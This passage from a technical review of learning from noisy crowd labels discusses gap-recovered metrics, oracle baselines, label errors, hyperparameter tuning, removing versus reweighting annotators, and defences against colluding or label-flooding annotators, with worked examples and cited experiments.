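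Both ratios divide by the distance between the oracle and the floor, so they become meaningless when that distance is small. For example, the oracle in *Clean or Annotate* trained on 12,000 gold labels, and the naive baseline on the same number of labels sampled from real annotators, one per item. Averaged over three models, the oracle scored 82.0 and the baseline 81.5 on detecting offensive language. On sentiment, the scores were 62.0 and 61.3.

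For DistilRoBERTa alone, the sentiment gap was 0.1 points. The paper does not report gap recovered, but anyone who calculated it from the published scores would get these results:

| Training data or method | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels (oracle) | 57.3 | 100% |
| One label per item (naive baseline) | 57.2 | 0% |
| Mixing the model's own predictions into the labels | 57.4 | 200% |
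| Relabelling the items the model was least sure of | 56.5 | −700% |
| Majority vote on a third as many items | 55.8 | −1,400% |

Scores on this task had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, so another set of runs could easily have put the oracle below the baseline and reversed every sign in the last column.

A rough formula shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. If each accuracy has a standard error s and their errors are independent, then a gap recovered of R has a standard error of about

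s√(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)/G

where G is the gap between the oracle and the naive baseline. On offensive language, each average covers nine runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so s is about 0.17. The best method scored 81.8 and recovered 60% of the gap, with a standard error of 41 percentage points. With the same s and the 12-point gap of the invented example, the standard error would be under 2 percentage points. The formula is too optimistic when G is close to zero, because the true gap might then be zero or negative.

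Correct labels for all 12,000 items would have improved offensive-language detection by only half a point. A gap this small means that no method of handling annotators could have gained much. Cutting the data to 4,000 items and taking a majority vote on each lowered performance by 1.1 points, so the amount of data mattered more on this task than the quality of the labels.

The ratio can fall below zero. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested models on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of them, the strong model did worse than the weak model that had supplied its labels, so the gap recovered was negative. If the ceiling is well above the floor, a negative ratio means that training on the weak labels did harm.

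The ratio is misleading if the ceiling is below the floor. With a floor of 90%, a ceiling of 89% and a method at 88%, the ratio is (88 − 90)/(89 − 90), or 200%, even though the method is the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid in such cases and leaves those cells of its results table blank. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* uses plain accuracy in its main text because the differences in gap recovered between weak models were not informative.

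The safest practice is to publish all three accuracies with their spread, and to add the ratio only when the gap is several times its standard error. Averaging ratios across tasks is also risky because a task with a tiny gap can dominate the mean. Burns and colleagues report the median across their language tasks, which limits this problem.

### How a method can beat the oracle

Halpern and colleagues describe their oracle as an upper bound, and it usually is one. But in *Clean or Annotate*, several methods tied with or beat the oracle on particular models. The researchers attribute this to limited tuning, since they tried only six combinations of settings for each method. If the oracle happened to get poor settings, a method with worse labels but better settings could beat it.

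The labels treated as correct may also contain errors. Some gold labels in *Clean or Annotate* are majority votes of three to five annotators. Halpern and colleagues used hospital billing codes as the truth, although they call such codes "generally unreliable" for determining what a patient had. A method that overrules bad labels might also overrule some of these errors, while the oracle learns them.

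Even a correct single label per item leaves out information. If 30 of 50 people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 20 see a dog, the label "cat" doesn't show that the image is ambiguous. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) measured the effect of this omission on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes for each of 10,000 images. They trained the same network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits.

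| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.728 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.626 |
| Soft labels (share of votes for each class) | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.510 |
| One vote per image, redrawn on every pass | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.505 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.553 |

Training on the annotators' votes instead of the majority label cut calibration error by almost three quarters. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The last column measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the spread of human answers, so it favours models trained on that spread. The other two columns do not favour them in this way, although the difference in accuracy is small.

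Label smoothing makes every label slightly less certain by the same amount, whether or not people disagreed about the image. It improved calibration much less than soft labels did, which suggests that the benefit of soft labels comes mainly from knowing which images are ambiguous rather than from softening labels in general.

A few votes per image may be enough to get some of this benefit. In a separate experiment with five random splits, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five simulated votes per image, drawn from the full set. Soft labels based on those five votes gave a loss of 0.586, well below the 0.728 from using the majority label of all the votes. Redrawing a single vote on every pass lowered the loss to 0.560. All these results come from one dataset and one kind of network.

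An oracle trained on one correct label per item can be worse calibrated than a model trained on the raw votes. A developer who needs reliable probabilities should compare methods with an oracle trained on the distribution of votes from many careful annotators.

Mixup shows another way a method can beat the oracle. It trains the model on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages memorisation and often helps even when the labels are correct. In the table, it has the highest accuracy and the worst calibration. Many methods for noisy labels include similar regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. If such a method beats an oracle trained without regularisation, the improvement may have nothing to do with repairing labels. At least one method for learning from noisy preference labels has also beaten training on clean ones.

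The oracle should use the same regularisation as the method it is compared with. For example, annot-mix, a method for learning from many annotators, includes mixup, so its oracle should use mixup too.

### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels affect every model in the comparison. On a two-way choice, if a share ε of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

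ε + (1 − 2ε)a

At ε = 0.1, the invented accuracies of 80%, 86% and 92% become 74%, 78.8% and 83.6%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.6, but the method still recovers exactly half of it. Random errors in the test labels make the estimated share of the gap recovered less precise without biasing it.

Errors that the training and test labels share are more serious. If the same annotators label both sets and consistently mistake sarcasm for abuse, the naive baseline scores higher for learning their mistake than an oracle trained on correct labels does for avoiding it. In the study by Halpern and colleagues, the oracle's training labels and the test labels both came from billing codes, so the oracle could improve its score by learning how the hospital bills. The methods trained on rules based on drugs and phrases had less chance to do so, so the true gap may be smaller than the measured one.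 The researchers say their results support conclusions about which method is better, but not about absolute accuracy.

Public datasets can have many such errors. Gröger and colleagues examined Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, with diagnoses taken from the captions of two online atlases. Medical crowd workers judged 32% of the diagnoses clearly wrong. The accuracy of an oracle trained and tested on the original labels would be a poor estimate of how well a model could diagnose skin disease.

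### Replacing the oracle on real data

A developer with real annotators and no trusted labels can pay experts to relabel a random sample. The sample has to be random, because relabelling only the items that look suspicious would make the annotators seem worse than they are.

A small sample is most useful for testing models. If two models are compared and only one is right on 10% of items, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points on 500 test items. That is precise enough to confirm a 6-point gain from removing annotators but not a 2-point gain. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 test items.

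A larger sample can also provide a small oracle. The developer trains one model on the sample with the experts' labels and another on the same items with the annotators' labels. The gap between the two models is an estimate of how much the bad labels reduce performance at that sample size. This estimate may not hold for the full dataset, because random errors average out as the data grow but systematic ones do not.

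Experts also disagree. Gröger and colleagues had three practising dermatologists check 400 of the judgements about wrong diagnoses. The experts' majority agreed with the crowd on only 67% of them, compared with 96% of judgements about whether two images were near-duplicates. On the diagnosis judgements, agreement among the three experts was about 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer should therefore have several experts label some of the same items and report how often they agree.

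The wording of the question matters too. The dermatologists had to say whether the existing diagnosis was clearly wrong, under instructions to accept unlikely but possible diagnoses. Gröger and colleagues note that asking people to label the images from scratch gives markedly different results.

Software that flags suspicious labels is not yet a good substitute for experts on hard data. Gröger and colleagues tested several such programs on the skin photographs. The best one ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the human labels for CIFAR-10, the same program did so 61% of the time.

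### Tuning on clean labels

Researchers who have true labels for an oracle can also use them to tune their method, for example to choose its learning rate or decide when to stop training. This makes the method look better than it would in a project where only noisy labels exist.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this can matter. On language tasks, stopping training when the strong model was most accurate on true labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the weak labels to choose when to stop. They call using true labels this way "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

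Tuning on clean labels can also distort comparisons, because it helps some methods more than others. When the weak model was far behind the strong one, choosing the stopping point on true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points for ordinary training but only about 5 for training with the confidence term. The confidence term already reduces overfitting to the weak labels, so there was less overfitting left for the clean labels to prevent.

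The same problem can arise during development. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels many times while designing them. To limit the effect, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, reviewed 15 earlier studies of methods for learning from many annotators and found none that systematically tuned settings on noisy labels. Some studies used default settings, and others tuned on true labels. How the settings are chosen can change which method looks best. On a set of news articles, one method had the lowest error with default settings but came fifth after tuning on true labels, while another, MaDL, rose from ninth to first.

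Tuning can also change the gap recovered on the same data. One of the datasets has 700 training songs in ten genres and is made deliberately hard by keeping only the worst two labels for each song. The calculation below uses majority voting as the naive baseline.

| Settings | Majority voting error | MaDL error | Oracle error | Gap recovered by MaDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.5% | 59.9% | 24.6% | 28% |
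| Tuned | 73.3% | 47.4% | 18.8% | 47% |

Tuning lowers the oracle's error by almost six points, even though its labels were already correct. Comparing a tuned method with an untuned oracle would make the gap look smaller than it is. In the tuned row, the settings for majority voting and MaDL came from noisy labels alone, so their improvement did not require clean ones.

Herde and colleagues tested 13 methods on 35 datasets, which they built from five collections of real human labels. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and compared several ways of choosing among them. Choosing with true labels was the most reliable overall, but the best ways of choosing with noisy labels came fairly close. Even scoring the settings against a majority vote was much better than using the default settings.

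Noisy labels can guide tuning for the same reason that random test errors do not bias gap recovered. If the errors are random, a model with higher true accuracy also has higher measured accuracy, so the best settings still score highest when there are enough items. If the errors are systematic, the settings that best reproduce the annotators' mistakes can score highest instead.

Herde and colleagues accept tuning on true labels when a project could realistically obtain them. In that case, the comparison should also include a model trained directly on those true labels. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests with systematic errors, such a model beat one trained on all the labels without correction.

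## Choosing between removal and reweighting

Removal discards some useful labels, while reweighting keeps some that are little better than noise. A useful way to compare them is to work out how many correct labels would train a model as well as the annotators' labels do under each method. This number puts both methods on the same scale as the clean-data oracle.

### What a weighted label is worth

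Suppose a model has to learn whether a certain word in a comment goes with "yes" or "no". The signal is weak, so among comments that contain the word, a true "yes" is only slightly more common than a true "no". With "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, the average true answer is a small number ε. The calculation has four steps:

1. An annotator with reliability p shrinks this average. Their labels average aε, where a = 2p − 1.
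2. Each label has a variance of 1 − a²ε². Because ε is small, this is close to 1 for good and bad annotators alike.
3. If each annotator gives n labels, and each label has the annotator's weight w, the weighted total has a mean of εΣnwa and a variance of Σnw², where the sums run over annotators.
4. The squared mean divided by the variance measures how clearly the signal stands out. It is ε²(Σnwa)²/Σnw² for the annotators' labels and ε²N for N correct labels.

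The annotators' labels are therefore worth

N = (Σnwa)²/Σnw²

correct labels. Doubling every weight changes nothing, so only the ratios between weights matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σnwa)² is at most (Σnw²)(Σna²), and the two are equal only when w is proportional to a. The best weights are therefore proportional to 2p − 1, and with them the labels are worth Σna² correct ones. One label from a careful annotator (p = 0.9) is worth 0.64 of a correct label, and one from a weak annotator (p = 0.6) is worth 0.04.

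These weights differ from the log-odds weights for votes. They are nearly proportional for annotators close to chance, since log(p/(1 − p)) is about 2a when a is small. They diverge for better annotators, which is why the earlier ratio of careful to weak annotators' weights was 4 to 1 in training but 5.4 to 1 in a vote.

The difference arises because a vote decides the label of a single item. A perfect annotator's answer settles that label, so the log-odds weight has no upper limit. Training fits a pattern across many items. Even a perfect annotator will give one label to nearly half of the comments containing the word "no" and the other label to the rest, so one perfect label is only weak evidence about the pattern, and its weight can't exceed 1.

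### The ten annotators again

In the running example, ten annotators each label 1,000 separate items. Six are careful (a = 0.8), two are weak (a = 0.2), one is random (a = 0) and one is adversarial (a = −0.8).

| Treatment | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|
| Everyone, equal weights | 1,936 |
| Drop the adversarial annotator | 3,004 |
| Also drop the random one | 3,380 |
| Also drop both weak ones | 3,840 |
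| Also drop one careful one | 3,200 |
| Best weights that are zero or above | 3,920 |
| Best weights, negative ones allowed | 4,560 |
| All labels correct (clean-data oracle) | 10,000 |

Removal at the right cut-off nearly doubles the value of the labels. The best non-negative weights add only 80 (2%) to that, all of it from the two weak annotators. Allowing negative weights adds another 640, because a negative weight flips the adversarial annotator's labels and makes them as good as a careful annotator's. A developer who flipped those labels, dropped the weak and random annotators and weighted everyone else equally would get a value of 4,480. Most of the advantage of reweighting over removal in this example therefore comes from flipping one annotator's labels.

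Earlier, dropping both weak annotators looked better by error rate, but keeping them looked better by the surplus of correct over wrong labels. By this calculation, dropping them is better than giving them full weight. Removing a small share s of the labels multiplies the numerator by about 1 − 2sa/ā, where ā is the average of a over all the labels, and the denominator by 1 − s. Removal therefore helps when a is below about half the average. Once the adversarial and random annotators have been removed, the average is 0.65, and the weak annotators' 0.2 is well under half of that.

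Reweighting has a larger advantage over removal when reliability varies gradually. Suppose ten annotators have reliabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, again with 1,000 labels each. With equal weights, their labels are worth 2,025 correct ones. The best removal drops the lowest four annotators and raises this to 2,535, while the best weights raise it to 2,850, 12% more than the best removal. Removal does worse because it discards three annotators who are better than chance, along with one who is not, and treats the remaining six as equals although their reliabilities range from 0.70 to 0.95.

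A large supply of weak labels also favours reweighting. If a source with p = 0.6, such as a crude automatic rule, labelled 16,000 items, its labels would be worth 640 correct ones, the same as a careful annotator's 1,000. Adding them at full weight to the six careful annotators' labels would lower the total from 3,840 correct labels to about 2,910, while adding them with the best weights would raise it to 4,480.

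These figures are illustrative and assume one label per item, a weak signal, errors that are equally common in both classes and unrelated to an item's content, and annotators who label similar mixtures of items. Where the signal is strong, careful annotators' labels vary less than the calculation assumes and should get somewhat more weight. The figures also don't measure accuracy, since doubling the number of correct labels might raise one model's accuracy by ten points and barely change another's.

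The calculation also leaves out the gaps in coverage that removal can create, so it undervalues a weak annotator who is the only source of labels for some kind of item.

### With reliabilities estimated from gold questions

The comparison so far uses the annotators' true reliabilities. Suppose the developer instead estimates each annotator's reliability from 20 gold questions and sets the weight to twice the share answered correctly, minus 1. This weight has a standard error of 0.13 for a careful annotator and 0.22 for a weak one. Under removal, the developer keeps annotators who get at least 14 right. The version with flipping also inverts the labels of those who get 6 or fewer right. The table gives approximate averages over random variation in the test scores.

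| Annotators | Method | True reliabilities | 20 gold questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | Removal | 3,840 | 3,700 |
| Original ten | Non-negative weights | 3,920 | 3,700 |
| Original ten | Removal and flipping | 4,480 | 4,300 |
| Original ten | Signed weights | 4,560 | 4,300 |
| Even spread | Removal | 2,535 | 2,300 |
| Even spread | Non-negative weights | 2,850 | 2,600 |

For the original ten annotators, estimation error makes non-negative weighting worse than correct removal. Removal based on the same gold questions also gets worse, so the two methods perform about equally. Flipping still adds the equivalent of about 600 correct labels, whether the developer uses negative weights or a simple rule. For the evenly spread group, weighting still outperforms removal.

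About half of the loss from noisy non-negative weights comes from the six careful annotators. They should have equal weights, but one who gets all 20 gold questions right receives a weight of 1.0 and one who gets 16 right receives 0.6. Removal avoids this by giving both the same weight. With 100 gold questions each, non-negative weights would be worth about 3,880, slightly more than correct removal.

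Flipping an extreme annotator's labels is fairly safe even with 20 questions, because someone with p = 0.1 almost never gets half of them right. A weak annotator gets fewer than half right about 13% of the time, so a rule that flipped the labels of everyone who scored below 10 would sometimes invert an honest annotator's labels. Signed weights do less damage in such cases because a score just below half gives a weight just below zero.

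A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* also suggests that the kind of weight matters. Non-negative reliability weights barely improved on a simple majority vote. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels markedly better, and a classifier trained on its labels was also better. Dawid–Skene's weights can be negative and have no fixed maximum, and either difference could explain the better results.

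### Why weights can fade in large networks

The calculation also assumes that a weight keeps its effect throughout training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this assumption often fails in networks large enough to fit every training label. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and multiplied the loss on one class by weights as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most of them made no visible difference.

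By then, differently weighted networks also mostly agreed on individual photographs. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer for a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Using a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting probably raises the 82% figure, but the weightings clearly had not produced very different classifiers.

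The usual loss explains why. Let m be the margin, meaning the log-odds that the model gives to a training label. When m is large, the label's pull on the model is about e^(−m). A weight of ¼ changes this to

¼e^(−m) = e^(−(m + 1.4))

so reducing the weight to a quarter has the same effect as adding 1.4 to the margin. That is a big change when the margin is 2. But a network that already fits every label can keep lowering its loss by increasing all the margins, and at a margin of 50 an extra 1.4 hardly matters.

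Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Training converges to the boundary with the widest margin whatever the weights, which affect only how quickly it gets there. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear.

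*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives an intuitive reason for the linear result. Giving an item a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and extra copies do not move the widest-margin boundary. Deleting the item can move the boundary, and the proof by Xu and colleagues does not apply to removal because it requires every weight to be above zero.

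Changing the weights during training does not necessarily help. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend the result to weights that vary from step to step, provided they settle at values above zero. They prove that a very wide network trained this way with a squared loss ends up close to the same network trained with equal weights. Regularisation changes this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training labels.

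Wang and colleagues argue that the weights lose their effect because of the shape of the loss, rather than the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail with a slower one, such as 1/m. The pull of a label is then 1/m², so a label with a quarter of the weight has the same pull at half the margin, however large the margins become. On two image datasets with unbalanced classes or groups, this loss made the weights effective again and raised test accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss.

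These studies mostly concern classes or groups of correctly labelled items, so applying them to annotators requires some inference. In the closest test, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The network still fitted every label, and the weights still had little effect. A network trained this way would presumably also memorise a weak annotator's mistakes, even if that annotator's labels had only a small positive weight. The loss proposed by Wang and colleagues may not prevent that, because it too lets the network fit every label. Removal prevents it because the network is never trained on the deleted labels.

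Discarding data did keep its effect in these experiments. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not restore the balance. Wang and colleagues found that discarding items from over-represented classes or groups was a strong baseline. Both results show that giving data a weight of zero can have a very different effect from giving it a small weight, but neither shows that removing annotators works better than reweighting them.

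A developer can also keep the weights effective by stopping training before the network fits every label. Fine-tuning of language models may already stop early enough. Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the training data, while the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, partly restored the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the strength of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights, which makes it hard to know how much reweighting has occurred.

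The effect of weighting annotators' votes does not fade during training, because the votes are combined into labels before training starts. Soft labels also keep their effect. If an item counts as 0.8 of a "yes" and 0.2 of a "no", the network can't fit both answers perfectly, and the loss on that item is lowest when the network gives "yes" a probability of 80%.

### Direct experiments

Few experiments appear to apply both removal and reweighting to the same annotators and compare the trained models. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare one of the two methods with training on all the labels.

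Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, weighted whole sources of data by comparing them with a small trusted set. For each source, they looked for the classifier whose error rates on that source and on the trusted set differed most, and called the difference the source's discrepancy, d. They then chose weights α, which sum to one, to minimise

Σαd + λ√(Σα²/m)

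where m is the number of items from each source and λ is a setting tuned on the trusted set. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over many items.

The solution combines removal with reweighting. Any source whose discrepancy exceeds a threshold gets a weight of zero. Below the threshold, the weight per item falls linearly as the discrepancy rises.

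Konstantinov and Lampert first tested this on positive and negative reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product in turn, they trained a linear classifier using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 28.9% |
| Each source rescaled separately, then combined | 29.8% |
| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
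| All reviews, equal weights | 31.2% |

The standard errors were about 0.2 points, so the advantage is clear but small. The reviews differed because the products differed, not because of bad labelling, so this is only indirect evidence about annotators.

A second test was closer to the problem of bad annotators. The researchers divided animal photographs into one trusted group and 59 other groups of 500, then corrupted some of the 59. They used six kinds of corruption, including shuffling a group's labels and giving all its items the same label, and repeated the test for 85 attributes such as "black", which gave 510 comparisons at each level of corruption. They counted one method as better only if its average error was lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

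| Corrupted groups out of 59 | Weighting better than using all data | Weighting better than using trusted data only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 of 510 | 505 of 510 |
| 30 | 370 of 510 | 487 of 510 |
| 50 | 468 of 510 | 442 of 510 |
| 59 | 484 of 510 | 0 of 510 |

In every other comparison in the table, the two methods tied. Weighting therefore protected the model when most sources were bad and still used the good ones. When no good source remained, it did as well as training on the trusted images alone. But the main experiments did not include a method that dropped the sources with the highest discrepancy and weighted the rest equally, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from graded weights.

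Work on EffiARA, a framework for organising annotation projects, includes examples of both removal and reweighting, but on different datasets. In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) had six students judge whether social-media posts repeated known false claims about the war in Ukraine. The researchers scored each student by agreement with the others and by consistency when relabelling the same posts at least two weeks later. They used these scores to weight both the training loss and the average of two students' labels.

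For both models, the weights raised the F1 score with soft labels and lowered it with a single hard label per post. TwHIN-BERT-large, a model trained on Twitter posts, went from 0.691 to 0.740 with soft labels and from 0.699 to 0.677 with hard ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, went from 0.730 to 0.756 with soft labels and from 0.738 to 0.726 with hard ones. The difference between each model's best weighted result and its hard-label baseline was significant for TwHIN-BERT-large (P = 0.008) but not for Llama-3.2-1B (P = 0.675).

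The larger gain is more plausibly due mostly to chance than to the weights. The students' combined scores ranged only from 0.959 to 1.038, so the most trusted student's labels counted about 8% more than the least trusted student's. By the calculation above, weights this similar would change the value of the labels by less than 0.1%, even if they matched the students' reliabilities perfectly. Scores also varied by several points between test folds, and the test set contained only posts on which two students had agreed with reasonable confidence.

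*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes the other example, a project to label how Chinese news stories frame events. The team removed one unreliable annotator and gave the work to an existing annotator with a high score. Average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Replacing an annotator avoids the data loss that removal causes but takes more annotation time. The improvement was also in agreement between annotators, not in the accuracy of a trained model.

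### Which method to use

With so little direct evidence, the choice depends mostly on how reliability varies, how well the developer can measure it and how long the model will train. The percentages in the table come from the worked examples.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few clearly bad annotators, the rest about equally good | Remove the bad ones | Ideal non-negative weights add only about 2% |
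| Reliability spread widely above chance | Reweight | Weights add about 12%, and keep their lead with 20 gold questions |
| A large supply of weak labels | Reweight | At full weight they do harm, but together they hold useful information |
| An annotator who inverts nearly every two-way answer | Flip the labels | This gains more than fine-tuning the other weights |
| Too few gold questions to tell most annotators apart | Remove or flip only the extreme cases | Detailed weights would mostly reflect luck |
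| Several labels per item | Take a weighted vote before training | The weights cannot fade |
| A large network trained until it fits every label | Remove, or reweight and stop early | Small positive weights may have no lasting effect |
| A weak annotator who is the only source of some kind of item | Reweight, or pay for new labels | Removal would leave a gap in the data |

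## Adversaries who coordinate or supply most of the data

Most of the methods described so far assume that annotators make their mistakes independently and that nobody supplies most of the labels. People who want to corrupt a dataset can break both assumptions by agreeing on wrong answers, choosing which items to label, or submitting far more labels than anyone else.

Suppose 100 annotators label 1,000 items, with five labels per item and 50 per annotator. Twenty of them have agreed on a wrong answer for every item, and the other 80 are always right. If the developer assigns items at random, the colluders hold a majority on about 5% of items. If annotators pick their own items, the colluders can put three labels on each of 333 items and decide the majority label for a third of the dataset.

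Judging annotators by agreement then favours the colluders. They match the majority on every item they labelled, so the first round of Dawid–Skene rates them 100% reliable. It rates the honest annotators 83% reliable, because they disagree with the majority on a sixth of their labels.

### Reputation scores

Ibrahim and colleagues note that defences against collusion treat the adversaries as outliers and try to filter them out. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) do this without gold questions in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*. Their algorithms need binary choices, several labels per item and an honest majority. Their definition of an adversary covers anyone who does not behave like the honest annotators, including people who always press "yes" out of laziness.

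Both of their algorithms look only at items on which annotators disagree. On each such item, the "yes" side and the "no" side each get one penalty point. The soft-penalty algorithm splits each point equally among the annotators on that side, then averages each annotator's penalties. If four annotators say "yes" and one says "no", the four get 0.25 each and the dissenter gets 1.

If there are no adversaries, the developer assigns items at random and annotators are better than chance on average, then more reliable annotators have lower expected penalties. With adversaries who always say "yes", an honest majority is not enough. The share of honest annotators multiplied by their average reliability must exceed one half, and true "yes" items must not be too common. With five labels per item and an average honest reliability of 0.8, the paper's formula gives these limits:

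| Honest annotators | Always-"yes" adversaries get higher average penalties if |
|---|---|
| 90% | fewer than 72% of items are truly "yes" |
| 70% | fewer than 37% of items are truly "yes" |

A suitable threshold identifies nearly all of these adversaries in a large project if the conditions hold and the number of labels per annotator grows with the logarithm of the number of annotators. The threshold also flags honest but unreliable annotators.

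Colluders can defeat the soft penalty. Suppose 100 honest annotators are always right and each labels 50 of 1,000 items, giving each item five correct labels. Six colluders give the wrong answer on all 1,000 items. They are 6 of the 106 annotators but supply 6,000 of the 11,000 labels. Majority voting gets every item wrong, and so does Dawid–Skene when it starts from the majority vote. Each honest annotator has a soft penalty of 1/5 and each colluder 1/6, so removing the six annotators with the highest penalties would remove six honest ones.

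The hard-penalty algorithm gives each point to a single annotator on that side, spreading the points as evenly as possible, and adds up each annotator's points instead of averaging them. In this example, the 100 honest annotators share 1,000 points, or 10 each, while the six colluders share another 1,000, or about 167 each. If the developer then accepts, for each item, the answer whose penalised annotator has the lower total, all 1,000 labels are correct. Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from any other strategy. With honest annotators like these, six adversaries could corrupt at most 120 of the 1,000 labels.

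Adding up points also penalises honest people who label many items. The hard penalty therefore suits projects where the adversaries label many items, and the soft penalty suits those where they label few.

On five real datasets, using these scores to remove up to ten annotators improved the accuracy of six label-combining methods by an average of 9.8%. This is the accuracy of the combined labels, not of a model trained on them.

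No method that uses only the labels can stop every attack. Jagabathula and colleagues show that k adversaries can sometimes become indistinguishable from k honest annotators. The danger is greatest where a small group supplies all the honest labels on many items. If the same five honest people label a batch of 1,000 items, five adversaries can, in the worst case, cause errors on at least 500 of them. Random assignment reduces this risk because each annotator then shares items with many others.

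*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) instead compares annotators in pairs. It assumes that more than half of the annotators are good, with an error rate of at most ε, and that the rest have error rates of at least 4ε. Two good annotators disagree on at most 2ε of items, while a good and a bad annotator disagree on at least 3ε. At ε = 5%, those limits are 10% and 15%. The algorithm links pairs that disagree on less than 2.5ε of items, and the largest linked group contains the good annotators. Colluders may agree perfectly with one another, but they end up in a smaller group. The method depends on no annotator having an error rate between ε and 4ε.

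### One account that floods the dataset

When each example gets only one label, other annotators cannot outvote a bad one. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) tested what happens when one adversary supplies most of the labels or several adversaries join the project.

The simulated annotators were neural networks. For handwritten digits, each network was trained on 200 correctly labelled images and then mislabelled about 7.6% of new ones. For photographs of house numbers, each was trained on 20,000 images and mislabelled about 9% of new ones. Honest annotators gave their network's best guess, while adversaries gave its second-best guess, which is usually the wrong digit most easily confused with the right one. When an adversary's best guess was wrong, its second could be right by accident. In one run with three adversaries, this would have happened on 1,168 images.

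| Test | Images | Annotators and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Digits | Nine honest with 1,000 labels each, one adversary with 0 to 49,000 |
| Flooding | House numbers | Four honest with 20,000 each, one adversary with 0 to 424,000 |
| Several adversaries | Digits | Ten with 5,800 each, 0 to 9 of them adversarial |
| Several adversaries | House numbers | Five with 100,000 each, 0 to 4 of them adversarial |

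At the largest flood, the adversary supplied about 84% of the labels in both datasets.

Dawson and Polikar compared their own defence with DivideMix, SEAL and PLC, three leading methods of the time for learning from noisy labels. Those methods received all the labels in one pool, with no record of who gave them. The defence used that record in three stages:

1. Train a separate model of each annotator, using that annotator's labels and everyone else's images without their labels. The aim is to reproduce the annotator's answers, right or wrong.
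2. Have each model label the images its annotator did not see. With ten annotators, every image now has one real label and nine predicted ones. Combine them into a single label with a method for repeated labelling.
3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels with DivideMix, to deal with the honest errors that remain.

All three comparison methods failed as the adversary supplied more data, while the three-stage defence stayed accurate even at the largest amounts. Without its third stage, the defence still withstood the adversary, but honest annotators' errors made it less accurate.

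The pooled methods use a network's own predictions to find or correct suspect labels. When one adversary supplies most of the labels, the network learns the adversary's pattern, and the honest labels start to look like mistakes. In the three-stage defence, the adversary's 49,000 bad labels produce only a very accurate model of that one annotator. This model supplies one in ten of the labels on each image, even though the adversary supplied 84% of the original labels.

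Counting annotators instead of labels also makes the defence vulnerable when many annotators are adversaries. In the tests with several adversaries, it tolerated a larger share of them than the other methods did, but it too failed when there were very many. One person could exploit this by opening several accounts, since each would get its own model and vote. A coordinated group would also be harder to outvote than the simulated adversaries, which each gave their own second guess, so their wrong answers were often split between several digits.

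The tests show how the methods responded to growing attacks. Dawson and Polikar say the results are not benchmark scores, and they did not tune any method on correct labels. They could not use CIFAR-10 because it was too small to train good simulated annotators and still leave enough images to label. The defence needs a separate model for every annotator and enough labels to train each one, so it cannot be used in a project where thousands of people give eight labels each.

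### Why it helps to know the source

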